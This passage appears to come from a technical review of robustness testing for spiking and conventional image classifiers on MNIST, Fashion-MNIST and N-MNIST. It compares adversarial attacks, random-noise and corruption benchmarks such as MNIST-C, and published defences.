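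Network size is the main limit on these proofs. Each neuron can fire or stay silent at each step, so the number of possible states can double with every neuron added. The smaller of Liang and colleagues' two network designs has 778 neurons, which have 7,780 chances to fire over ten steps. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) names this growth in states as a common limitation of earlier formal methods, which modelled neurons as timed automata or Markov chains and proved properties such as steady firing. Some of these methods worked on circuits of only a few neurons, which researchers could then combine into larger ones.

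For very small perturbation budgets, a researcher could verify even a large deterministic network by trying every allowed change. An N-MNIST recording with 23,120 cells has 23,120 versions with one flipped cell and about 267 million with two. At 10,000 classifications a second, checking all of these would take about seven and a half hours per recording, while checking every combination of three flips would take more than six years.

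## Tests with random noise and image corruptions

Attacks and proofs both deal with the worst change that a perturbation budget allows. In a noise test, the researcher draws the change at random, without looking at the network, and measures how often the network makes a mistake. For an input x with the label y, the noise error is the probability

P( f(x + δ) ≠ y ),

where δ is the random change. The researcher then averages this over all test inputs. Suppose one permitted change in a million fools the network on a particular input. That input is a full error in the worst-case count, but it adds only about a millionth of an error to the noise result.

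### Why random trials miss what an attack finds

In the earlier example of a linear classifier for MNIST images, every weight has a size of 0.1, so FGSM with ε = 0.1 can lower the score by 7.84. If an image scores 2 above the decision threshold, ε = 0.026 is enough to change the classifier's answer.

If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the change in the score has a standard deviation of 0.1 × 0.1 × √784 = 0.28. A fall of 2 is about seven standard deviations and has a probability of less than one in a trillion. A researcher who tried a million random changes would almost certainly find no mistake, although the attack needs only one step.

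If random noise causes a failure with probability p, the chance that n random trials all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a one-in-a-million failure and 10,000 trials, this chance is 99%. If none of the n trials fails, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 0.03% for 10,000 trials. This bound holds for random noise but doesn't rule out an adversarial image.

An image can also be close to a misclassified input even if noise rarely causes a mistake. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel has a typical ℓ2 length of 2.8, but its standard deviation along any one direction is only 0.1. If a linear classifier misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image, the nearest misclassified input is 0.23 away, a twelfth of the typical length of the noise. Real networks have curved boundaries between classes, so this calculation is only a rough guide for them.

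### MNIST-C

The standard corruption test for MNIST comes from Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*. They applied 15 corruptions to the MNIST test images:

- shot noise and impulse noise, which can arise in a camera
- glass blur and motion blur
- shearing, scaling, rotation and translation
- brightness, fog, and a vertical stripe in which black and white are swapped
- spatter, a dotted line and a zigzag drawn over the digit
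- Canny edges, which replace the digit with its outline

MNIST-C contains 15 corruptions, chosen from an initial 31 because they were realistic and caused different kinds of failure. Before this selection, each of the 31 was set to a severity that caused mistakes but left the digit readable, as checked by eye. MNIST-C is based on ImageNet-C, the set of corrupted photographs that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, but it has one severity of each corruption instead of five.

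The simplest score is the mean error over the 15 corrupted sets. Mu and Gilmer also used the relative mean corruption error, which Huang and colleagues took as the model for rmAE. For each corruption, it divides the rise in a network's error by the rise in a baseline network's error. The score is the average of these 15 ratios as a percentage, so the baseline scores 100.

They tested an ordinary convolutional network, three adversarially trained ones and two unusual designs. One of these was a capsule network, whose neurons work in groups, and the other was ABS, which compares the image with digits that it generates itself. Converted from accuracies to errors, the results were:

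| Network | Clean error | Mean error, 15 corruptions | Relative mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1, ordinary training | 0.8% | 9.3% | 100 |
| Conv2, trained on PGD attacks | 1.6% | 21.2% | 449 |
| Conv3, trained on PGD attacks | 1.6% | 22.5% | 579 |
| Conv3, trained on attacks from a generator network | 1.1% | 20.0% | 497 |
| Capsule network | 0.6% | 23.9% | 531 |
| ABS | 1.0% | 18.6% | 234 |

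(The published means are slightly better because they include the clean images as a sixteenth set.)

The adversarially trained networks made 2.1 to 2.4 times as many mistakes as the ordinary one. The harm was very uneven, as the errors of Conv1 and Conv2 show:

| Corruption | Conv1, ordinary | Conv2, trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 2.7% | 55.4% |
| Impulse noise | 4.8% | 42.5% |
| Stripe | 8.5% | 37.5% |
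| Fog | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| Zigzag | 8.2% | 29.9% |
| Other ten, mean | 10.7% | 11.7% |

On Canny edges, one of the other ten, Conv2 did better than Conv1, with an error of 20.2% against 32.8%.

Mu and Gilmer cite an earlier finding that the PGD-trained network had learned to treat pixels above about 0.5 as white and the rest as black. This works well against an ℓ∞ attack on MNIST, where most pixels are close to 0 or 1. With ε = 0.3, a black pixel can rise only to 0.3 and a white one can fall only to 0.7, so the threshold removes the whole perturbation. But if fog or extra brightness raises the background to 0.55, the same threshold turns it white. Thresholding depends on MNIST's images being nearly black and white. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training greatly improves accuracy.

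Conv1 has a different architecture from Conv2 and Conv3, and Mu and Gilmer didn't report an undefended version of either defended design, so some of the gap may be due to architecture. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) also found severe drops and no significant overall benefit from adversarial training on MNIST-C, but its tests included the same PGD-trained network, so the result is only partly independent. Training with Gaussian noise did help, and worked best with a standard deviation of around 0.5.

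The relative score can depend heavily on a single corruption. Brightness raised the ordinary network's error by only 1.9 points but raised the PGD-trained Conv3's error by 88.1 points. This ratio of 46 contributes 309 of the 579 points in Conv3's score. The ranking also depends on the measure, since the capsule network has the highest mean error but Conv3 has the worst relative score.

A low mean error on MNIST-C is weak evidence that a network will handle new corruptions if it has trained on the same corruptions it is tested on. When Mu and Gilmer trained Conv1 on 30 of their 31 corruptions and tested it on the one left out, its average accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. Training on all 31 raised it to 98.0%. Training on the other corruptions sometimes increased the error on the one left out, from 4.0% to 14.6% for scaled digits and from 8.5% to 24.6% for striped ones.

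Readers also need to check which MNIST-C a paper used. *RECAP* (2026) uses the name for a different set of 15 corruptions, in the style of ImageNet-C, with five severities each. The set includes snow and frost, which are not among Mu and Gilmer's 15.

### The corrupted version of Fashion-MNIST

*Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) introduced Fashion-MNIST-C. According to its Hugging Face page, the dataset uses shot and impulse noise, glass and motion blur, shearing, scaling, rotation, and changes to brightness, contrast and saturation. It also inverts some images and flips or turns others. Flipping a shoe doesn't change its correct label, but most shoes in Fashion-MNIST point left, so a network may never have learned to recognise one that points right.

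Only eight of these corruptions are in MNIST-C. Most also have a randomly chosen severity, so some images are barely altered and others are very hard to classify. A higher mean error on Fashion-MNIST-C than on MNIST-C could therefore be due to clothes being harder to classify than digits, the choice of corruptions or their severity.

Weiss and Tonella made the dataset to compare methods that pick out the inputs a network has probably misclassified, so that people can check those first. An earlier study had compared such methods on adversarial images. Weiss and Tonella objected that an attack usually stops as soon as the network picks a wrong class, when it still gives similar probabilities to more than one class. One method that looks for such similar probabilities had scored over 98% on adversarial MNIST images in the earlier study, where a random order would score 50%. It scored 87.8% on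 MNIST-C and 72.4% on Fashion-MNIST-C in Weiss and Tonella's test. The networks and test sets differed between the studies, but the lower scores fit their objection that attacks produce an unusual kind of mistake.

### Missing, spurious and mistimed events

An event camera can record events that didn't happen, miss real ones or give them the wrong timestamp. Tests of spurious and missing events on N-MNIST seem rare, but MNIST-DVS, another set of event-camera recordings of MNIST digits, is a close substitute. In *A Spatial-channel-temporal-fused Attention for Spiking Neural Networks* (2022), researchers added random events to these recordings at increasing rates and, separately, deleted events or whole frames. They averaged the results over ten trained networks of each type. Their attention mechanism, which gives more weight to informative parts of the recording, made the networks more robust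 to the added noise.

Huang and colleagues tested on N-MNIST only without noise, but they also built a set of gesture recordings with a wider range of corruptions. It has six types at five severities: deleting events at random, deleting very active pixels, imposing a pause after each event, adding noise events, shifting events in time, and shifting them in space. The settings would need adjusting for N-MNIST, because the 40,000 to 200,000 noise events added to each gesture recording are 10 to 48 times the number of events in an average N-MNIST recording.

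The same noise percentage can add very different numbers of events, depending on how many time intervals a recording is divided into. *Spike-TBR* (2025), a study of how to turn events into frames, added an extra event at each pixel with probability p in each time interval. With p = 1%, an N-MNIST recording would gain about 116 events if it had ten intervals and about 3,470 if it had 300. An average recording has so few events that the larger number equals 83% of them.

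The same study used real noise, which the researchers recorded by pointing an event camera at a still background. Networks with the new encoding, though trained on synthetic noise, were more robust to the recorded noise than networks with the older encoding. This is better evidence of robustness to real camera noise than tests with synthetic noise alone, because real faults may cluster at certain pixels or times.

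The hardware that runs a spiking network can also lose spikes. *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a spiking network for MNIST stayed above 85% accuracy when 10% of its spikes were randomly deleted. Shifts in time affected the network more strongly, although the two effects are hard to compare because deletion is measured as a percentage of spikes and shifts are measured in time steps.

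Dipu and colleagues shifted N-MNIST events in time at random as a control for their retiming attack. The random shifts almost never fooled their spiking network or their GRU, so the two would have looked about equally robust in a noise test, although the attack fooled the GRU far more often than the spiking network.

### Noise and attacks on the same spiking networks

Huang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on Fashion-MNIST, using three-layer, fully connected spiking networks run for four time steps. They compared ordinary spiking neurons with dendritic ones, which process their inputs in one or more branches before combining the results.

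The noise test added Gaussian noise to the test images in steps of 0.05, up to an amplitude of 0.50. After training on clean images, the dendritic networks were more accurate than the ordinary network at every noise level. After training on images with noise of amplitude 0.10, the networks with two branches did best. The attack test used FGSM with ε up to 0.20 and scored the networks by rmAE, the average rise in error relative to the ordinary network's. Ten of the twelve dendritic designs beat the ordinary network.

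Dendritic neurons usually do better in both rankings, but the rankings don't match completely. Under attack, two dendritic designs did worse than the ordinary network, and the best design had a single branch. After training with noise, the best design had two branches. Huang and colleagues show most individual results only in plots, so the rankings can't be fully compared.

Even the partial agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. With default settings, the dendritic networks were already 0.7 to 1.4 points more accurate than the ordinary network on clean images, so they had an advantage in the noise test before any noise was added. FGSM takes only one step and depends on a surrogate gradient, so the networks might rank differently under a stronger attack. Huang and colleagues also tested images made to fool a separate conventional network and found a similar trend. This reduces the concern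 about surrogate gradients, but such images are usually a weaker test than a good white-box attack.

*Spike timing reshapes robustness against attacks in spiking neural networks* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2023) also found broad agreement between results under random noise and under attack. It compared spiking networks trained directly on Fashion-MNIST with one converted from a trained conventional network. The directly trained networks did better both when random input spikes went missing and under a black-box FGSM attack. But black-box attack images tend to work best on networks similar to the one used to make them, so the attack ranking may partly reflect how similar each network was to that one.

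Training on PGD attacks makes a network much harder to attack with small ℓ∞ perturbations, but on MNIST-C, the networks trained this way did far worse than the ordinary one on brightness, fog and impulse noise.

### Claims that noise tests can support

A noise test can support a claim such as "this network misclassifies 5% of digits under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1". With 10,000 independent trials, the margin of error is about ±0.4 percentage points. Because the test doesn't search for mistakes, a better search algorithm can't overturn the result and gradient masking can't distort it. Mu and Gilmer see this as an advantage over claims of adversarial robustness, which later attacks have often refuted.

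To use these tests to support a claim about a sensor, the researcher has to show that the test noise resembles the sensor's noise in both strength and pattern, most directly with recordings from the actual camera. The researcher should also say whether the network was trained on the same kind of noise, and report the error for each corruption separately, since a mean can hide an error of 55% on one of them.

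None of this supports a claim of adversarial robustness, because an attacker doesn't choose changes at random. Finding a random change within the budget that fools the network proves that an adversarial input exists, but failing to find one proves very little. Defences built for noise can fail for the same reason. For example, the background activity filter removes isolated camera noise from event recordings, but it did little against three of the attacks that Marchisio and colleagues tried on N-MNIST.

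## What studies of the datasets reveal

The PGD-trained networks that did badly on fog and extra brightness in MNIST-C get part of their robustness from MNIST's pixels, most of which are almost completely black or white. Fashion-MNIST and N-MNIST have their own peculiarities, which affect robustness scores in other ways.

### MNIST's black and white pixels

Suppose a network starts by turning every pixel above 0.5 into 1 and every other pixel into 0. A pixel with value v gives the same result after any permitted change if

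|v − 0.5| > ε.

For a black or white pixel, the left side is 0.5, so the threshold undoes any smaller change, including one of 0.3. On a purely binary image, the rest of the network receives the same input with or without the attack, so attack error equals clean error.

MNIST digits have grey pixels along the edges of their strokes. At ε = 0.3 an attacker can push any pixel between 0.2 and 0.8 across the 0.5 threshold, and at ε = 0.1 any pixel between 0.4 and 0.6. Flipping these pixels mostly makes a stroke a little thicker or thinner.

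Adversarially trained networks learn to threshold pixel brightness. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry and colleagues (2017) inspected the first layer of two of their MNIST networks. In both networks, only 3 of the 32 filters were in use. Each had a single nonzero weight, so it computed ReLU(αx − β) for every pixel x. If α = 1, a pixel with a value below β − ε gives zero both before and after an attack that changes it by at most ε. The later layers therefore received three copies of the image, each thresholded at a different brightness.

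Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, built thresholds into a network by hand. They replaced the first layer with two fixed filters, ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε)), and trained the network in the ordinary way. At ε = 0.1 it was nearly as robust as the best networks of the time. Madry and colleagues copied the features of their robust networks into a new one by hand, but PGD fooled it on every test image. The difference may be due to a larger perturbation budget, since Madry and colleagues ran other MNIST tests at ε = 0.3. Thresholds alone may be enough only when the budget is small.

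Schmidt and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for why binary images are easier. They compare two artificial datasets, each with two classes of opposite patterns. The first adds Gaussian noise to every value, while the second contains only values of −1 and +1, some of which flip at random. In both, a single training example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%. Under an ℓ∞ attack with a fixed budget, the number of examples needed for the Gaussian data grows roughly with the square root of the number of pixels, whatever the training method. One example is still enough for the binary data if the classifier applies a threshold first.

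Their experiments show a similar contrast. An adversarially trained MNIST network was around 90% accurate under attack, with similar figures for training and test images. A CIFAR-10 network trained the same way correctly classified all the training images under attack, but only 47% of the test images.

Thresholds can also make a network look more robust than it is. A ReLU has a gradient of zero below its cut-off, so PGD cannot detect that making a pixel brighter would eventually push it past the threshold. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports threshold filters in an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, but not in networks trained against ℓ1 attacks (which limit the sum of all changes) or ℓ2 attacks. The ℓ∞ network was also the only one of these to resist gradient-based attacks well but do badly against attacks that use only the predicted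 class, which suggests gradient masking.

Thresholding can harm the classification of grey clothing. If a sleeve has a brightness of 0.45, an attacker with ε = 0.1 can raise it to 0.55. A threshold at 0.5 then makes the sleeve white instead of black, so a change of 0.1 becomes a change of 1. Thresholding also removes shading that a classifier may need to tell a shirt from a coat.

This argument is based on how thresholds work, not on a test with Fashion-MNIST. The nearest evidence comes from CIFAR-10, where Schmidt and colleagues found that threshold filters made no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues' small network had a much higher certified error on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST, which also fits the argument, but clothes are harder to classify than digits, and that could also explain the gap.

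A researcher could separate the two causes with a method from *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019). The method smooths MNIST digits to make their edges greyer, and pushes the pixels of CIFAR-10 images towards 0 and 1, while keeping the images recognisable. If pushing Fashion-MNIST pixels towards 0 and 1 made networks much more robust, with about the same clean error, grey pixels would be a major cause of the networks' low robustness on the original images.

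### When a small change alters the digit

A threshold can also erase differences that change the correct label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows two images that a person reads as a 1 and a 4 but that become identical after a threshold at 0.5. A network that receives the thresholded images must give both the same label, so it misclassifies at least one. An ordinary robustness test can't detect this error because it keeps the original label as the correct one after any permitted change.

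Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) checked that assumption with people in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, a later version of this work. For each of a random set of MNIST test images, they looked for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then changed the test image to look more like its match. For the ℓ0 measure, they grouped the differing pixels into clusters and changed only some of the clusters, which was enough to turn an 8 into a 3. For ℓ∞, they always used the full perturbation budget. They made 100 images for each measure, and one of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

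Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unmodified. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people gave the image the same label and this label differed from the original one. The unmodified digits caused almost no disagreement: everyone gave the same label to 98 out of 100, and over 90% agreed on the other two. The altered digits had these success rates:

| Budget | Automated | By hand |
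|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| ℓ0, no fixed limit | 55% | not given |

The successful ℓ0 changes affected a median of 25 pixels, about 3% of the image. Like attack errors, the success rates are lower limits, because a better search might find a label-changing perturbation where this one failed. At ε = 0.4, the person using an image editor succeeded far more often than the algorithm.

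Tramèr and colleagues then tested the altered images on a network from Zhang and colleagues' work on certified training. For 87% of the test images, this network provably gives the dataset's label under any change within ε = 0.4. On images altered automatically within the same limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time. It agreed with people on 60% of these images according to the paper's introduction, and 63% according to the results section. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

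People changed their answers on 37% of the automated images and 88% of the manual ones, so a network that never changed its answer would disagree with them on those images. A proof that the network's answer stays the same would be correct, but it would guarantee the wrong answer for many images.

A better robustness score can mean a worse classifier. Some images can be changed, within the permitted limit, so that people see a different digit. A classifier that always gave the same label as people would change its label on those images, and a standard test would count each change as an error. Its worst-case error would therefore be at least the share of such images. At ε = 0.4, that share is 88%, so its worst-case accuracy would be at most 12%, while the certified network's is at least 87%.

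The two shares also have to overlap. If 87% of images have a certified answer and 88% have a label-changing perturbation, at least 87 + 88 − 100 = 75% have both. On each of those, the certified network is sure to misread an image that most people agree about. (The 88% comes from only 50 images, so its margin of error is about ±9 points.)

The same problem exists at ε = 0.3, the usual large budget for MNIST. The automated attack gives an estimate for h of 21% or more, with a margin of about ±8 points. The lowest certified error in the benchmark by Mao and colleagues was 6.05%, so about 94% of images had a certified answer. At least 15% of images would then have both a certified answer and a change within the budget that alters the digit. Once a network's worst-case error at ε = 0.3 is below roughly 21%, the network can improve further only by ignoring changes that alter the digit.

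Tramèr and colleagues also compared several networks on the automated images whose label had changed for people. These are the shares on which each network agreed with the new label:

| Network | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS, a version of ABS | 0% | 8% |
| Trained on PGD at ε = 0.3 | 0% | 16% |

The undefended network did best in both columns, although they cover only a few dozen images. Binary-ABS had a reported accuracy of 60% under ordinary attacks at ε = 0.4, but it disagreed with people on 92% of these images.

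(The networks agree with people more often at ε = 0.4 than at 0.3 because a larger change is more likely to move a network's answer.)

In a further comparison, networks trained with larger PGD budgets agreed with people less often. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse on these images than an undefended network. But the study didn't measure how often a change of 0.1 or less alters the digit for people. Such a change probably rarely does, since it leaves a white stroke at 0.9 or above and a black background at 0.1 or below. Low errors at ε = 0.1 are therefore easier to trust as a measure of robustness.

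Tramèr and colleagues think a network's predictions can stay the same despite such visible changes, while it still classifies ordinary digits well, because MNIST contains clues that are too robust. One is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which helps to identify an 8 in this dataset and hardly changes under an attack with ε = 0.4, but has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. When they rotated and shifted the digits slightly during adversarial training, the networks' labels matched people's more often, though still less often than those of a network trained without attacks.

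Both versions of the study acknowledge that MNIST can be a poor dataset for research on adversarial inputs. Jacobsen and colleagues explain that its pixels are nearly binary and its classes are mostly well separated. Tramèr and colleagues used it anyway because, in 2020, it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained networks to withstand large perturbations. On harder datasets, networks failed at perturbations too small for this conflict to show up. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same conflict on those datasets once networks become more robust, and note that changes of 32/255 on CIFAR-10 can already be meaningful to people.

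### Fashion-MNIST's overlapping classes

That study doesn't report comparable figures for clothing. People might change their answers at a lower perturbation budget on Fashion-MNIST, because at 28×28 pixels a shirt and a coat may differ only in a few shades of grey.

The undefended classifiers described earlier, including the support vector machine, had clean errors of 10% to 13% on Fashion-MNIST. These similar results suggest that some of the difficulty is in the images, but the classifiers were all fairly simple, and a larger network may do better. Some of the misclassified images could show garments that nobody could classify at this size, some could have wrong labels, and some are surely the classifier's mistakes. Error rates don't distinguish these cases, so researchers would have to show a sample of the images to several people, as Tramèr and colleagues did with the unmodified digits,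 and see where they disagree with each other or with the dataset's labels.

An attack can only turn correct answers into wrong ones, so with a clean error of 10% it can add at most 90 percentage points. That limit rarely matters, but a 10% clean error makes a large difference when the attack is weak. At Liang and colleagues' smallest budget for the undefended convolutional network on MNIST, the error under attack was 18.7%, and the attack caused 18.4 points of it. The undefended network on Fashion-MNIST had a similar error under attack, 19.7%, but 10.0 points of that was clean error and the attack caused only 9.7. The MNIST attack therefore added almost twice as much error.

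In this Fashion-MNIST test, the defence could also have reduced error only slightly. The defended network had a clean error of 18.0%, so even if every attack on it had failed, attack error would have fallen by 1.7 points, from 19.7% to 18.0%. That is well within the sampling margin of about ±6.6 points, so the test could not have shown a clear benefit for any defence with that clean error.

Images that look alike but have different labels limit the robustness of any classifier. Suppose a shirt and a coat in the test set differ by no more than 2ε at any pixel. The image halfway between them is then within ε of both. A classifier can give that image only one label, so it must be wrong for the shirt or for the coat. If a test set of n images contains k such pairs, with no image in two pairs, any classifier's worst-case error under perturbations of up to ε per pixel is at least k/n.

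At ε = 0.1, the images in a pair can differ by at most 0.2 at each pixel. There may be few such pairs even in Fashion-MNIST, because a slightly different outline changes some pixels by more than that. But a researcher can count them without training a network or running an attack, and the count would show whether a perturbation budget is reasonable for the dataset.

If 2% of the Fashion-MNIST test labels were wrong, a classifier that recognised every garment would have a clean error of 2% and an attack error of at least 2%. Wrong labels would affect both defended and undefended networks, so most of the effect would cancel out in the attack-error reduction. It would remain in a certified error and in a comparison between Fashion-MNIST and a dataset with cleaner labels.

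Test images that also appear in the training set can make a network look better than it is, because the network may have memorised them. Memorising seems to help more under attack than on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues withstood attacks on all its training images but on fewer than half of the test images. If 1% of the test images had been copies of training images, they could have raised its accuracy under attack by about half a percentage point. The 1% is only an example, not an estimate for Fashion-MNIST. A clothing catalogue might contain many near-copies, such as two photographs of the same shoe. Researchers could find most of these copies by searching for the closest training image to each test image, then report attack error with and without them.

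### Whether N-MNIST requires spike timing

Iyer and colleagues found in 2018 that N-MNIST doesn't require a network to use timing. If a spiking network withstands attacks on N-MNIST, its robustness therefore may not come from the timing of its spikes.

They removed the timing and gave what was left to a conventional network. For each recording, they counted the ON events at each pixel during the first of the three camera sweeps and divided by the highest count in that recording. This produced an ordinary 34×34 grey image. A convolutional network trained on these images classified 99.23% of the test set correctly, while the best spiking network in their comparison had 98.66%. (The formula in the preprint adds up the times of the events instead of counting them, which would have left some timing in the images. The journal version corrects the formula and reports the same accuracy.)

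In the 2021 version, Iyer and colleagues also counted events over all three sweeps and got 99.18%, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of sweep. By then two spiking networks had reached 99.45% and 99.61%, and the researchers now called their own result only comparable to the best. On 10,000 test recordings, the gap to the first network is about as large as the sampling margin, and the gap to the second is larger. Timing might explain part of these gaps, but so might better design, since the researchers hadn't tried to build the best possible conventional network.

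By contrast, the same type of network reached only 71.01% accuracy on time-collapsed recordings of hand and arm gestures, while other published methods reached between 93.64% and 97.4%. Clockwise and counterclockwise arm circles look much the same once time is collapsed, so a network needs the order of events to tell them apart. In N-MNIST, the camera makes the same three movements in front of every digit, so the order of events mostly reflects those movements.

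Iyer and colleagues also trained spiking networks with a rule that strengthens a connection if its input spiked before the neuron did. With a memory of 215 milliseconds, about twice the length of a sweep, the rule practically counts spikes, while with a memory of 20 milliseconds it depends on their timing. After one pass through the training data, the best accuracy was 82.46% with the long memory and 76.25% with the short one. This is weaker evidence than the time-collapse experiment, because the network with the short memory may have done worse for lack of events rather than because timing is useless. It learned only part of each digit, since its memory was too short to include events from earlier in the sweep.

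Walters, Bethi and colleagues (2025) accept the conclusion in *NeuroMorse*, where they rate the importance of temporal structure in N-MNIST as low. However, they rely on the same experiments, so their rating is not independent support.

High accuracy on N-MNIST, with or without an attack, is no evidence that a network uses spike timing. Some of the networks that researchers attack could not have learned to use it. For example, the N-MNIST network in *Adversarial attacks on spiking convolutional neural networks for event-based vision* got its weights from a conventional network trained on recordings summed over time. Its neurons also don't leak, so when their inputs arrive has little effect on how they add up. Learned timing can't explain any robustness that such a network has.

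To test whether timing makes a spiking network more robust, a researcher could train the same network twice, once on the original recordings and once on copies in which the events at each pixel have random times. The researcher would then attack both trained networks by adding or deleting the same number of events. If both were equally robust, timing would not be the source of their robustness. A benefit from timing is more likely to appear on a dataset such as one of gestures, where timing helps with classification.

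The time-collapse experiment shows that a network can classify N-MNIST without timing, but trained spiking networks may still use timing. Yu and colleagues' retiming attack, which only moves spikes to other time bins, succeeds often enough to show that some of these networks depend heavily on timing.

The same attack could not affect a network whose input is only the total event count at each pixel over the whole recording, so its error under attack would stay at the clean error of about 0.8%. Attacks that add or delete events could still affect such a network. It might be more vulnerable to them than a network that uses timing, which could in principle learn to ignore events that don't fit the camera's movement.

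## Reading published defences side by side

Two papers on the same dataset often differ in the network, the encoding, the attack and its budget. Four papers on spiking networks show how much a reader can still compare. In one, Liang and colleagues trained networks with S-IBP and S-CROWN.

In *A Novel Noise Injection-based Training Scheme for Better Model Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained spiking networks without surrogate gradients. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who developed CROWN-IBP.) They add random noise to every neuron's potential and record how the loss L responds. The gradient for a weight is then the average of

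L · x · z / σ,

where x is the input that the weight multiplies, z the random draw and σ the noise level. If the loss tends to be high when z is positive, the neuron fires too readily, and training lowers the weights of its active inputs.

In *HoSNNs*, Geng and Li (2023) ran an ordinary trained network on clean images and recorded each neuron's average potential at every time step. In their defended network, a neuron's threshold rises while its potential is above this average and falls while it is below, which counteracts unusual activity. Lin and Sengupta compared training rules rather than defences. Some of these rules send the error signal back through fixed random numbers instead of the network's own weights.

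| | Liang and colleagues | Zhang, Jiang and colleagues | Geng and Li | Lin and Sengupta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets (of the three) | All three | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
| Network | Fully connected; convolutional | One hidden layer of 50 neurons (MNIST) | Convolutional | Convolutional |
| Image encoding | Random spikes | Not stated | Direct input | Not stated |
| Time steps | 10 | Not stated | 5 | 3 to 15 |
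| Clean accuracy, undefended | 99.7% MNIST, 89.7% Fashion-MNIST, 98.7% N-MNIST (convolutional) | 91.8% MNIST, 72.3% Fashion-MNIST | 92.9% | 99.3% |
| Attacks | Iterative gradient attack | FGSM, 15-step PGD, five others | FGSM, 7-step PGD, two others | FGSM, 3-step PGD |
| Pixel budget, 0–1 scale | Up to 0.19, or half that | 0.1 | 0.031, with a curve up to 0.25 | 0.063 to 0.376 |
| Inputs attacked | 300 | 1,000 | Not stated | Not stated |
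| Metric | Attack error | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy under attack | Share of clean accuracy lost |

Accuracy under attack is 100% minus attack error. The rest of this comparison uses accuracies, as most of these papers do.

### Which results can be compared

Clean accuracies are the easiest to compare, but Zhang, Jiang and colleagues split MNIST at random into training, validation and test images instead of using the standard test set.

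Lin and Sengupta's attack results are hard to compare with the others because they appear only in plots, as relative losses. Their PGD also can't reach its larger budgets, because it takes three steps of 0.07 and so can change a pixel by at most 0.21, while the largest budget is 0.376.

Liang and colleagues' undefended, fully connected MNIST network kept 80.7% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.104. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' undefended network kept 31.5% under PGD at almost the same nominal budget, 0.1. The two results are comparable only if Liang and colleagues' ε is the maximum change in either direction, not the full width of the interval.

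On Fashion-MNIST, a comparison is possible because Geng and Li attacked their networks at many budgets. The budget of 0.1 is 25.5/255, which lies between two points on their curve:

| Network on Fashion-MNIST | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, 25.5/255 | PGD, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and Li, undefended | 2.7% | – | 0.0% |
| Geng and Li, new neurons and adversarial training | 47.9% | – | 5.9% |
| Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, undefended | – | 23.1% | – |
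| Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, noise-injected | – | 71.8% | – |

At 25.5/255, Geng and Li's defended network would have an accuracy between 5.9% and 47.9%. The noise-injected network's 71.8% is far above that range, although it never saw an adversarial image in training. Geng and Li trained against a budget of only 2/255, so their network is not a demanding standard at 25.5/255. An accuracy of 71.8% is possible, since the IBP-trained network in the earlier comparison of certificates has a proven accuracy of at least 76.5% on Fashion-MNIST at the same budget. But that network's training directly targeted worst-case changes, and noise injection doesn't, so the 71.8% is more likely to come from a weak attack than from real robustness.

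### Diagnosing the noise-injection results

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues report these accuracies for an undefended network, an ordinarily trained network with noise in its neurons, and a network trained with their method. BIM is PGD without the random start, and NAttack is a black-box attack.

| Dataset and network | Clean | FGSM | BIM | PGD | NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 91.8% | 42.6% | 40.2% | 31.5% | 82.0% |
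| MNIST, noise only | 76.3% | 57.8% | 56.8% | 52.3% | 68.6% |
| MNIST, noise-injected training | 92.3% | 81.4% | 84.0% | 82.7% | 85.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, undefended | 72.3% | 38.0% | 28.2% | 23.1% | 73.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, noise only | 34.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 15.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, noise-injected training | 74.6% | 73.0% | 72.4% | 71.8% | 73.0% |

In the third row, the MNIST network was 2.6 points more accurate under BIM than under FGSM, although BIM should be at least as strong an attack.

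Sampling error could explain a gap of this size. If the two attacks ran on separate samples of 1,000 images, the margin of error on the difference is ±3.4 points. If they ran on the same images, 26 more were classified correctly under BIM than under FGSM. That difference would exceed the margin of error only if fewer than about 170 images had different outcomes under the two attacks. However, the same reversal appears for all three iterative attacks, and again in a simplified version of the method, where accuracy was 82.0% under FGSM and 84.8% under BIM. This repetition makes chance a less convincing explanation, although the repeats probably used the same images.

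Randomness inside the network could also explain part of the gap, if the neurons stay noisy during testing. If 100 of the 1,000 images each had a 50% chance of being classified correctly, two runs of the same test would differ by up to about 1.4 percentage points in 95% of cases.

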